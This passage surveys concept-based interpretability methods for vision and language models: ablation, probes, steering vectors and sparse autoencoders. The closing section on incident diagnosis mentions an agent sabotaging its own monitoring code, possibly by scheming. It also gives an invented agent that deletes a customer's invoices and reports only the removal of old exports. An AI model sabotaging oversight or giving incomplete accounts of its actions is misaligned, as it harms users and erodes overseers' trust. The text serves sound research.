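Removing the snow from thousands of photographs is much harder than changing the contrast of a slide. In the ski-resort experiment described earlier, Bau and colleagues changed the activations instead of the pictures. To choose which units to remove, they switched off each of the 512 in turn and ranked them by how much worse the model became at recognizing a scene. They ranked the units on training pictures and measured the effect of removing groups of them on separate pictures, so that units ranked highly by chance would not inflate the result.

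| Units switched off | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy across all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other scenes followed the same pattern. Switching off the 20 most important units for each scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while switching off the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

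A label describes what a unit responds to, while this experiment also shows that the network needs the unit for a particular scene. The damage was specific, since overall accuracy hardly changed. Switching off 20 random units would have been a useful control. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) makes a similar check, comparing its deletions with the same number of random ones.

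But Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect and looked up labels such as "snow" afterwards. Removing the "snow" unit does not test what happens when the network loses the concept of snow, because other units may also respond to snow, and the "snow" unit may respond to other white surfaces.

In another experiment, they chose the units by label, switching off the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree" in a network that generates pictures of churches. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Other objects stayed, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. This supports the label much better, because the intervention affected trees and little else.

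Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees. An investigator who switched off a single "tree" unit might see no change and wrongly conclude that the unit plays no part. A unit's effect also depends on the surrounding image. When Bau and colleagues forced 20 "door" units to be active, doors appeared on buildings but almost never in the sky or on trees.

### Removing and swapping directions

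If a concept is spread over many units, an investigator can remove its direction from the activations. With a CAV *v* of length 1, the calculation is:

a′ = a − (a · v)v

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) includes a correction method that suppresses a shortcut by a projection of this kind. The CAV limits the method's precision. If the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" have a cosine similarity of 0.3, removing "red" from an activation that lies along "triangle" removes 9% of its triangle component. A change in the output could then come from either concept.

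*Why Fake?* (2026) instead describes a deepfake detector's activations as a combination of learned concepts, transfers the concept values from one picture to another and checks whether the prediction changes to match. The prediction did so 87.34% of the time. Changing concept values also corrected 99.8% of misclassified pictures. These results suggest that the concepts together capture most of the information the detector uses, but not that any one concept is named correctly.

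A model's accuracy at recognising concepts is a poor guide to how much it uses them. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) measured how much of the effect on the output passed through the active concepts in two bird classifiers. The share was 91.3% in a model designed for this purpose and 41.6% in a concept bottleneck model with similar concept accuracy.

### Can the score detect a wrong label?

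Even after a successful ablation, the name "snow" still depends on a matching score. Oikarinen and colleagues used two tests to check whether such a score can detect a bad label. A reliable score should fall in both tests, which IoU passed. The *missing labels test* removes the concept label from a random half of the pictures that have it, which imitates calling a cat unit "black cat". The *extra labels test* adds the label to random pictures until about twice as many have it, which imitates calling a dog unit "animal".

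Suppose a unit is active on all 100 cat pictures in a collection of 10,000 and on no others. The table shows three possible scores for the label "cat", with ties counting as one half in the AUC.

| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, counting whole pictures | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of active pictures that have the label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
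| AUC for telling labelled pictures from others | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |

Raters estimate the second score when they see only the pictures that activate a unit most. This score never fell in the extra labels test. The AUC hardly changes when labels for a rare concept are missing, because the few mislabelled pictures are outnumbered by thousands of others. With real units from image and language models, it fell noticeably in only 53% of cases.

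CoSy's main score is an AUC of this kind. Kopf and colleagues checked it on output units of a ResNet-18, whose classes are known. The correct label averaged 0.98 and random labels averaged 0.47. CoSy can therefore reject a label that is completely wrong, but a high score for "black cat" would not show that the unit ignores white cats.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones for units with known meanings. Correlation between the labels and the unit's activations did best, with an average precision of 0.88. IoU reached 0.81, and the share of pictures that activate the unit and have the label reached 0.67. IoU may do worse than correlation because it reduces each activation to high or low. None of these scores uses the network's output, so they cannot replace an intervention.

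### Unnatural pictures and activations

An edit must change only the concept. If the investigator covers the snow in a photograph with a grey patch, the model may react to the patch. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* describes earlier work that retrains the model on pictures with deleted regions, so that such gaps become familiar. But the retrained model is not the one the investigator wanted to explain. The shape of a gap can also reveal the class, as when deleting a mountain leaves a mountain-shaped hole.

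Changing activations can create similar problems. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two units whose normal activations lie within a circle. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1, and one picture has activations (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Combining the first value from the first picture with the second value from the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. They prove that nearly any shape has this problem if one makes enough swaps. They also found that three common techniques produced unnatural activations in practice.

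This can make a wrong explanation look right. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5). It outputs zero everywhere inside the circle, where x₁ + x₂ is at most about 1.41, but it outputs 0.5 at (1, 1). If this unit raises the class score, the investigator sees the increase she predicted, even though ordinary pictures never activate the unit that caused it.

Grant and colleagues stress that unnatural activations do not always invalidate a result, because the difference may not affect the later layers. The slides experiment gives some reassurance, since RCAV still ordered 91% of pairs correctly with a step ten times its usual size. Zero is an ordinary value for a unit that follows a ReLU, but it may be unusual for 20 important units to be zero at once in a picture of a ski slope.

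*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes keeping edits within the range of activations observed for each concept, or sampling values from those activations. It also requires that training has prepared the model for such edits. The range limit is sensible but not enough, because each value in (1, 1) is within its usual range but the combination is abnormal. An investigator could also measure how far the edited activations are from natural ones and check whether a smaller edit gives the same answer.

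The results of interventions still depend on the choice of pictures, as the failure to make doors appear in the sky suggests. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) explain face classifiers by estimating how likely a change in a concept is to produce a given prediction. They stress that people should interpret such an explanation only in the context in which it was generated.

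### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja avoid tests that delete concepts, partly because of these unnatural activations and partly because it is unclear what value would count as "absent". Their measure, SURF, leaves the network alone and checks whether the explanation contains enough information to calculate the network's outputs. An explanation gives each class a few concepts, each with an importance. SURF adds them up:

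predicted class score = sum of (importance of each concept × its strength in the picture)

It then converts the scores into probabilities p̂ and compares them with the network's probabilities *p* across all classes:

error = ½ × sum of |p − p̂|

An error of 0 means that the explanation reproduces the probabilities exactly, and 1 is the worst possible result.

Kumar and Ahuja tested the measure on explanations whose quality they already knew. For a perfect explanation, they used the weights of the network's last layer. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally randomized both the importances and the concept directions. The table compares SURF's error with the errors from two earlier ways of rebuilding the output.

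| Way of rebuilding the output | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| From the method ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| From the method ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's version ignores the importances, so it cannot detect that they are meaningless. ConceptSHAP's version, which trains an extra network to fill in what the explanation lacks, gave the random explanation a much higher score than the perfect one.

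Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover their own concepts. They used a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object, and each explanation had five concepts per class.

| Method | SURF error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
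| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest error in two other networks, but its error ranged from 0.226 to 0.567, so a good result for one network may not carry over to another.

This verdict is a little harsh on CRAFT, which usually picks the right class. Suppose the network gives a class a probability of 95%, while the explanation scores that class 2 points above each of the other 100. The explanation then gives the class a probability of only 7%, an error of 0.88. Scaling up all the scores would remove much of this error. But picking the right class is too easy a test, because explanations with random importances still picked it 97.5% of the time.

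According to Kumar and Ahuja, the results were poor partly because most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class, so the explanations work badly for other pictures. Adding concepts helped consistently only for MCD and HU-MCD, which represent each concept with several directions instead of one.

SURF applies only to the last layer, where each class score is a weighted sum, but most TCAV results concern earlier layers. SURF also ignores the concepts' names, so an explanation gets the same score whether a direction is labeled "snow" or "white surface".

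## The same choices in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Each layer outputs a list of numbers for every token, so an investigator can look for concepts in these activations much as she would in a vision model's, except that she has to choose texts instead of pictures.

She can train a *linear probe*, the same kind of classifier that produces a CAV, to recognise a property of a text. She can compute a *steering direction*, usually as the difference between the model's mean activations on texts with a trait and on texts without it. Adding this direction to the model's activations can change how the model writes. She can also train a sparse autoencoder, which learns its own dictionary of directions, called features. The table shows what she supplies in each case.

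| | Probe dataset | Concept set | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled texts | The properties that the labels name | Texts labelled as lacking the property |
| Steering direction | Contrast prompts and often the model's responses to them | A list of traits | Texts or responses without the trait |
| Autoencoder feature | The training text, and later the texts used to name the feature | No list, but a fixed number of features | None in training; inactive texts when naming the feature |

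There is some theoretical reason to expect concepts to form directions in language models. In *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025), the theory treats text as the product of hidden concepts and concludes that a model trained to predict the next token has activations of roughly this form:

activations ≈ A × (log-probabilities of the possible concept combinations, given the text) + b

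*A* is a fixed table of numbers and *b* is a fixed list of numbers. The model's representations of two texts that differ in only one concept should then differ along a direction for that concept. The result assumes, among other things, that the model predicts text about as well as possible and that the text nearly determines the concepts. It also helps only if the investigator can find texts that differ in just one concept, which is difficult.

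### Control tasks

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much this matters for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, using 45 tags and activations from ELMo, an early language model.

For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. If "run" drew the tag for adjectives, it was an adjective in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

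selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the large one performs nearly as well on a meaningless task. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech.

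Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps with both the linguistic task and the control task.

Later work disputed parts of this method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no weights to learn can solve the control task for every word it has seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained model. The control score therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, so selectivity is safest for comparing probes on the same layer.

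In 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as a baseline, describing them as random labels for inputs. If the inputs are whole prompts and each gets its own random label, no probe can predict the label of a new prompt, so control accuracy will be about 50% for any probe. The control needs random labels for something that recurs across prompts, as words do, such as topics or prompt templates.

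Even a highly selective probe may detect the wrong property. If all the harmful prompts in a dataset are questions and all the harmless ones are instructions, a probe can separate them perfectly by grammar alone. An investigator can check for this by testing the probe on harmful instructions and harmless questions.

### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on probes that detect harmful prompts. They used seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained each probe to separate one set of harmful prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. On held-out prompts from the same two sets, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate.

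They then tested the probes on three unfamiliar datasets: Dolly, whose prompts are harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, whose prompts are harmful. The table shows how many prompts the probes flagged as harmful for two of the models.

| Model | Harmful prompts used in training | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | BeaverTailsEval | 15.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
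| Gemma-3-4b | ForbiddenQuestions | 9.4% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in Dolly than of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. A badly placed cut-off might explain why a probe misses harmful prompts, but not why it flags harmless ones more often.

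To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In tests on three of the models, probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63–92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased these versions to remove the typical wording, the probes accepted 83–100% of them. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

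A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached accuracies of 84–100% on the original datasets. This shows that the datasets could be classified accurately without understanding harm, but it does not prove that the probes used the same cues.

The experiments are less informative about the language models themselves. The models may well encode harmfulness, but the training prompts did little to make the probes detect it. Adding harmless prompts like the one about bread to the counterexamples might produce a better probe. A probe for practical use would also need more varied training data than the two sets used here.

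### From a trait description to a direction

Many steering directions for personality traits follow the method introduced in *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025). Later papers describe its steps in some detail.

The investigator starts with a trait and a short description of it. "Evil", for example, might be described as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people. A language model uses the description to write a set of questions, a scoring guide and pairs of instructions, each with one that encourages the trait and one that suppresses it. According to *Steering at the Source* (2026), the original method used five pairs of instructions and 20 questions.

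The model under study answers the 20 questions under five instructions of each kind, which gives 100 answers per kind. A second model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended behaviour and for coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows the same procedure and keeps only answers that score at least 50 on both.

The investigator averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, then averages the results over the answers on each side. The persona vector *v* at a given layer is the difference between the two averages, a pattern-CAV computed from text.

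Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, then steer the model by adding this vector to the activations *h* as it writes:

new h = h + c × μ × v / (length of v)

Here μ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, so *c* = 0.1 would mean a push of 10% of that length.

The choice of counterexamples matters for language models as it does for vision models. *Steering at the Source* describes the instruction that suppresses the trait as neutral, whereas *Persona Matters* uses one that elicits the opposite trait. If "evil" answers are compared with deliberately harmless ones, the vector also includes whatever is unusual about the harmless answers. For example, if the harmless answers are full of warnings, a blunt but decent answer could look slightly evil.

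The filter can cause another imbalance. Both sides start with the same questions, so the topics would cancel out in the subtraction if every answer were kept. But a model might give evil answers about a lost wallet and refuse to give them about medicine. If the judge removes the refusals but keeps the harmless answers about medicine, the vector will partly represent the topic. Removing both answers to a question whenever the judge rejects either one would prevent this.

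This probe dataset also depends on the model under study, unlike a collection of photographs. Two models can give quite different answers to the same prompts, so a difference between their persona vectors may come from the answers as well as from how the models represent the trait.

The list of traits can be fairly long. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examines models with 53 traits and 40 prompts per trait.

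### Different directions with similar effects

Many different vectors can make the model write evil answers when added, so having this effect does not show that a vector represents "evil".

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) computed steering vectors from the same samples with different styles of prompt. The cosine similarity between two vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet vectors from the different styles steered about equally well on average. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found something similar when they computed persona vectors at different points in a model's training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones but could still steer the finished model.

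Two very different vectors can steer a behaviour equally well if the behaviour depends on one direction in the activations that lies halfway between them. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 are 86 degrees apart, but each is only 43 degrees from that halfway direction, which gives it a cosine of 0.73 with that direction. The rest of each vector may represent something unrelated, such as the style of the prompt.

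The prompts in a contrast pair can easily differ in ways unrelated to the intended concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), which argues that steering vectors are not uniquely determined, gives an example pair for formality. One prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance, and the other asks for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The two also differ in medium, recipient and probably length.

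Refusal shows the same pattern. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal had different directions, but that adding any of these directions made the model refuse more, even on harmless requests.

*PERSONA* (2026) varied the language model that writes the contrast prompts and reports that the resulting vectors remained effective for steering, even when a small open model wrote the prompts. This is good evidence that steering does not depend on one particular prompt writer. It does not show how similar the vectors were to one another, which matters more for explaining behaviour than for steering it.

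### When steering has the opposite effect

An average effect can also hide large variation between prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each item was a question with two answers, one displaying the trait. They subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other and averaged the differences over the training items.

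For each new question, they added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded how strongly the model preferred the answer with the trait:

preference = (score of the answer with the trait) − (score of the other answer)

The *steerability* is the slope of a straight line fitted to these seven values. A slope of 1 means one more unit of the vector raises the preference by 1, and a negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

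For several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions. The average slope can hide this. If half the questions have a slope of 1.0 and half have −0.4, the average is 0.3, and the vector appears to work. TCAV has the opposite problem because it counts the signs but ignores the sizes. An investigator would learn more from seeing both the average slope and the share of questions with a negative slope.

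Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the format of the questions. The answers were labelled A and B, and in some datasets also said "Yes" or "No". The team balanced these labels so that the answer with the trait was A as often as B. But for some datasets the vectors worked much better when that answer was B, and for others when it was A. Balancing the examples therefore doesn't guarantee an unbiased effect. It removes the label from the average difference, but the later layers may still respond differently to the same vector depending on the label.

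The vectors carried over fairly well to prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompts tended to be easy to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the original and new prompts. This is a drawback because people usually want to steer a model towards something it does not already do.

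The same datasets also tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, with a correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The correlation fits that conclusion, but each trait had only one dataset, so the trait itself could be responsible. Two independently written datasets for the same trait would help separate these explanations.

Both models are now old, and multiple-choice questions are a narrow test. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) again found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 3% to 50% of samples, depending on the dataset. More elaborate prompts did not clearly improve the results.

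### The training text of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of traits. It approximates each set of activations *h* by a sum:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Every text shares the same directions *d* but has its own strengths *z*, most of which are zero. Training reduces the squared error of this sum while limiting how many features are active. A language model then usually suggests a name for each feature by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't.

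The dictionary has a limited number of places, so training favours directions that reduce the error most often. Leaving out a feature costs roughly:

share of tokens on which it is active × its average squared strength on those tokens

If a model's reaction to a harmful request occurs on one token in a thousand in chats but one in a million in web text, a dictionary trained on chats is more likely to include that reaction, because it is a thousand times more common in the training data.

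In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested how the choice of training data affects a dictionary of features for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features, one on 400 million tokens of web text and the other on 400 million tokens of chats. They then measured how much of the variance in the chatbot's activations each dictionary could reproduce.

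| Training text | Variance reproduced on chats | Variance reproduced on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Web text | 75.4% | 80.8% |

These differences are moderate, but the gap was much larger for refusal, an important concept. The team computed a "refusal direction" as the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions, then tried to reconstruct it from each dictionary. A single feature from the chat dictionary reconstructed it better than 32 features from the web dictionary.

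The most relevant chat features were active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The closest web feature seemed to represent harm in general and was often active on words such as "bomb". Removing the chat feature's direction from the activations stopped more refusals than removing the web feature's direction, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction.

The dictionary's training text mattered more than which version of the model supplied the activations. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

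Kissane and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. They studied one small model and trained one dictionary for each combination of model and text, so chance may account for some of the difference. Their target also came from instructions in a chat format, which resemble the chat data more than the web text. Still, someone investigating a chatbot with a dictionary trained on web text should not treat a missing refusal feature as evidence that the chatbot has no concept of refusal.

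### Different dictionaries from the same text

The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the random numbers it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only those starting numbers.

An autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for adding it back. Paulo and Belrose paired features across the two dictionaries so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, once for each kind of direction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. By this standard, the dictionaries shared 42% of their features in Pythia 160M and 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of features appeared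 in only one.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description accurately predicted where it would be active. The closest match in the other dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. An investigator with only that dictionary might never think of court citations.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. Many features appeared in almost every run, while a smaller group appeared in almost none. The higher average is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap depends on the model and falls as dictionaries grow. Gerasimov and colleagues used half as many features as the Pythia dictionaries had and compared only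 one of the two directions.

They also found that removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features to compensate for these being active less often. Unstable features were also more likely to represent punctuation or fragments of words.

As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. This is a little like describing a map by north and east in one run and by the diagonals in another, so a name that fits an axis in one run may fit no axis in the other. This overlap is a good reason not to dismiss unstable features as noise, but it does not make their individual names more reliable.

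The finding is reassuring for describing a model's usual behaviour, but less so for diagnosing a rare failure. A feature that is active on very few tokens can have almost no effect on average and still matter in that failure.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead. They compared Gemma-2-2B dictionaries trained on little data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's standard for shared features. BatchTopK and ReLU are two ways of limiting the number of active features.

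| Training tokens | Features shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Features shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Once trained on 25 to 50 million tokens, the dictionaries generally preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that two dictionaries have found the same features. Some of the mismatch would probably remain between two dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens from different starting numbers.

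The choice of activations mattered as well as their number. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as different from each other as possible. The varied samples gave features with better descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but they also gave worse reconstructions. Someone who chooses a dictionary for its readable features may therefore get one that represents the model's ordinary activations less accurately.

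### Do the dictionaries beat plain probes?

If autoencoder features correspond to real concepts, they should make good inputs for a probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 tasks, such as recognising happy tweets or telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they chose the features whose average activity differed most between the two groups of texts and trained a linear probe on them.

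To make the comparison realistic, they imagined a practitioner who tries several ordinary methods and keeps whichever does best on a validation set, then added the autoencoder probes to her options. She would have chosen one for 14 of the 113 tasks, but her average result on new examples would have been slightly worse than without them. The autoencoder probes also brought no overall improvement when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

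On eight tasks with test examples altered to be unlike the training data, such as translated sentences or cartoon characters instead of historical figures, the autoencoder probes often generalised worse than plain ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) also reports an advantage for plain probes, in a study of whether a model recognises questions it can answer.

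The autoencoder probes do have one practical advantage over plain probes, which is that they have named features people can inspect and remove. One probe, meant to recognise the phrase "living room", used eight features, one of which was apparently about materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's AUC on translated sentences by 0.024.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend the dictionaries in *Position*. They argue that the poor results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, and that ordinary methods should do well there. A reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations, so a probe trained on it is at a disadvantage. Dictionaries are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified, such as what makes people click on a headline.

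This distinction is sensible, especially for an investigator who does not know what caused a failure, but it does not answer all the criticism. Kantamneni and colleagues also used autoencoders to look for unexpected clues and labelling errors in datasets, which is closer to discovery, and got similar results with simpler methods. The dictionary's training text and random initialization also limit what can be discovered, as the refusal and court-citation features show.

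Liu and colleagues suggest using supervised probes as an upper bound when judging how well a dictionary recovers concepts. This works only if the probe has learned the right concept. If a probe for harmful prompts responds to their phrasing, a dictionary could score badly for separating phrasing from harm.

### Which effects have been measured

Researchers have measured some of the problems found in vision models directly in language models. Probes can respond to accidental differences between datasets, steering directions change with the prompts, and dictionaries change with their training text. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* also tested its 1/N rule on text.

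Other parallels between vision and language models still rest partly on analogy. None of these experiments repeats the comparison by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who made CAVs for the same concept from two independently collected datasets. The comparison of prompt styles is the closest, but it reused the same samples, so it may underestimate the effect of using new ones.

Nicolson and colleagues' finding that CAVs disagree between layers may also apply only partly to language models. Their proof covers nonlinear steps in general, and language models contain many. But each layer adds its output to the activations it received, so a direction can change less across several layers than it would in a plain convolutional network. An investigator would have to measure how much it changes in her own model.

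The argument about learnability is harder to apply to language models because it depends on comparing concepts with the classes they explain, and a chatbot has no fixed list of classes. "Gave dangerous advice" could serve as a class, but someone would first have to decide which answers belong in it.

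## Which lessons hold when diagnosing a language-model incident

Incident diagnosis means explaining a specific misbehaviour already observed in a deployed model, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files. Aditya and Gerson imagine that a company catches its coding agent putting a bug into the code that monitors the agent. The agent could be scheming or confused, and the developer would need a very different remedy in each case. *Model Incrimination* also points out that concerning behaviour in general can have benign causes. Investigators should therefore be as ready to clear a model as to blame it, which *If we had a misalignment warning shot* also recommends.

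The cause may also lie outside the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists root causes that include poisoned training data, malicious instructions in the model's input and a swapped model. It also includes cases where a model works as designed and produces a harmful output without any attack.

An investigator testing whether stripes matter to a vision model's "zebra" classification has many zebra pictures and a single output number. A language-model incident may leave only one transcript, and the output is open-ended text and commands, so someone has to define what counts as the misbehaviour. The investigator also already knows the outcome, which makes it easy to find something suspicious in the transcript.

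In return, she can often rerun the model from the same starting point and count how often it misbehaves. If it does so in a share *r* of runs, the number of runs she needs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

That is about 300 runs for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. Starting each run just before the harmful act will usually raise the rate, but then she can't learn what led the model to that point. An outsider may not have the model at all. In an example from *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a regulator can demonstrate harmful behaviour in a substitute model but can't tell whether the original model or its input was at fault.

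### An invented incident

In this invented example, a customer tells a company's AI agent to delete some old exports by 5 pm and says it doesn't need to check with her. The exports folder contains a link to the folder with her current invoices, but the agent's file listing shows the link as an ordinary folder. The agent deletes everything, including 400 invoices, and reports that it has removed the old exports.

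Two investigators, Ana and Ben, have the transcript and the model. Ana suspects that the model's character caused the incident, so she tests "deception" and "carelessness". Ben suspects that the request caused it, so he tests "instruction-following" and "time pressure". They train a linear probe for each concept on short texts, then compare the incident's score on each probe with the scores of 10,000 ordinary sessions.

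| Concept | Texts with the concept | Counterexamples | Probe accuracy on new texts | Ordinary sessions that scored lower than the incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (Ana) | An agent lies about its work | An agent reports honestly | 70% | 60% |
| Carelessness (Ana) | An agent deletes files without opening them | An agent opens files before deleting them | 80% | 97% |
| Instruction-following (Ben) | An agent obeys a request | An agent declines a request | 93% | 55% |
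| Time pressure (Ben) | Requests with a deadline | The same requests without one | 99% | 99% |

Ana reports that the agent was careless, and Ben reports that it was under time pressure. Both calculated correctly, but each had only two possible answers, and none of those answers involved links between folders.

The counterexamples also shaped the scores. Ana's careless agents differ from her careful ones in whether they open the files, so her score adds little to a description of what happened. If she had used agents that safely empty a temporary folder without opening anything as counterexamples, the incident might have scored near the middle. Ben's probe responds to any request that has a deadline. About 100 of the ordinary sessions scored at least as high as the incident, and nobody lost files in them.

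Ease of detection matters too. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, a typical text with the concept outscores this share of the texts without it:

Φ(2 × Φ⁻¹(accuracy of the probe))

The share is over 99.9% for time pressure but only 85% for deception, so someone who reports whichever concept ranks highest will tend to report an easy one. Ana can't rule out deception either, because about one in five deceptive sessions would rank below the incident's 60%.

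To separate the explanations, Ana and Ben rerun the agent 200 times from just before the deletion, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Runs in which the agent deleted the invoices |
|---|---|
| None | 62 (31%) |
| Deadline removed | 58 (29%) |
| "No need to check with me" removed | 54 (27%) |
| File listing marks the link | 4 (2%) |
| Activations pushed away from "carelessness" | 14 (7%) |
| Activations pushed equally far in a random direction | 60 (30%) |

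Marking the link nearly eliminates the deletions, so the agent's mistake about the folder was the main cause. The deadline had little or no effect. The margin of error for the difference between two rates near 30%, each measured over 200 runs, is about 9 percentage points, so the deadline could still have contributed modestly.

Ana's answer has some merit, because a more cautious agent would have looked inside the folder and noticed the invoices. The company could therefore prevent similar losses by either fixing the file listing or training the agent to check more. But carelessness doesn't explain why the agent thought the folder was safe to delete.

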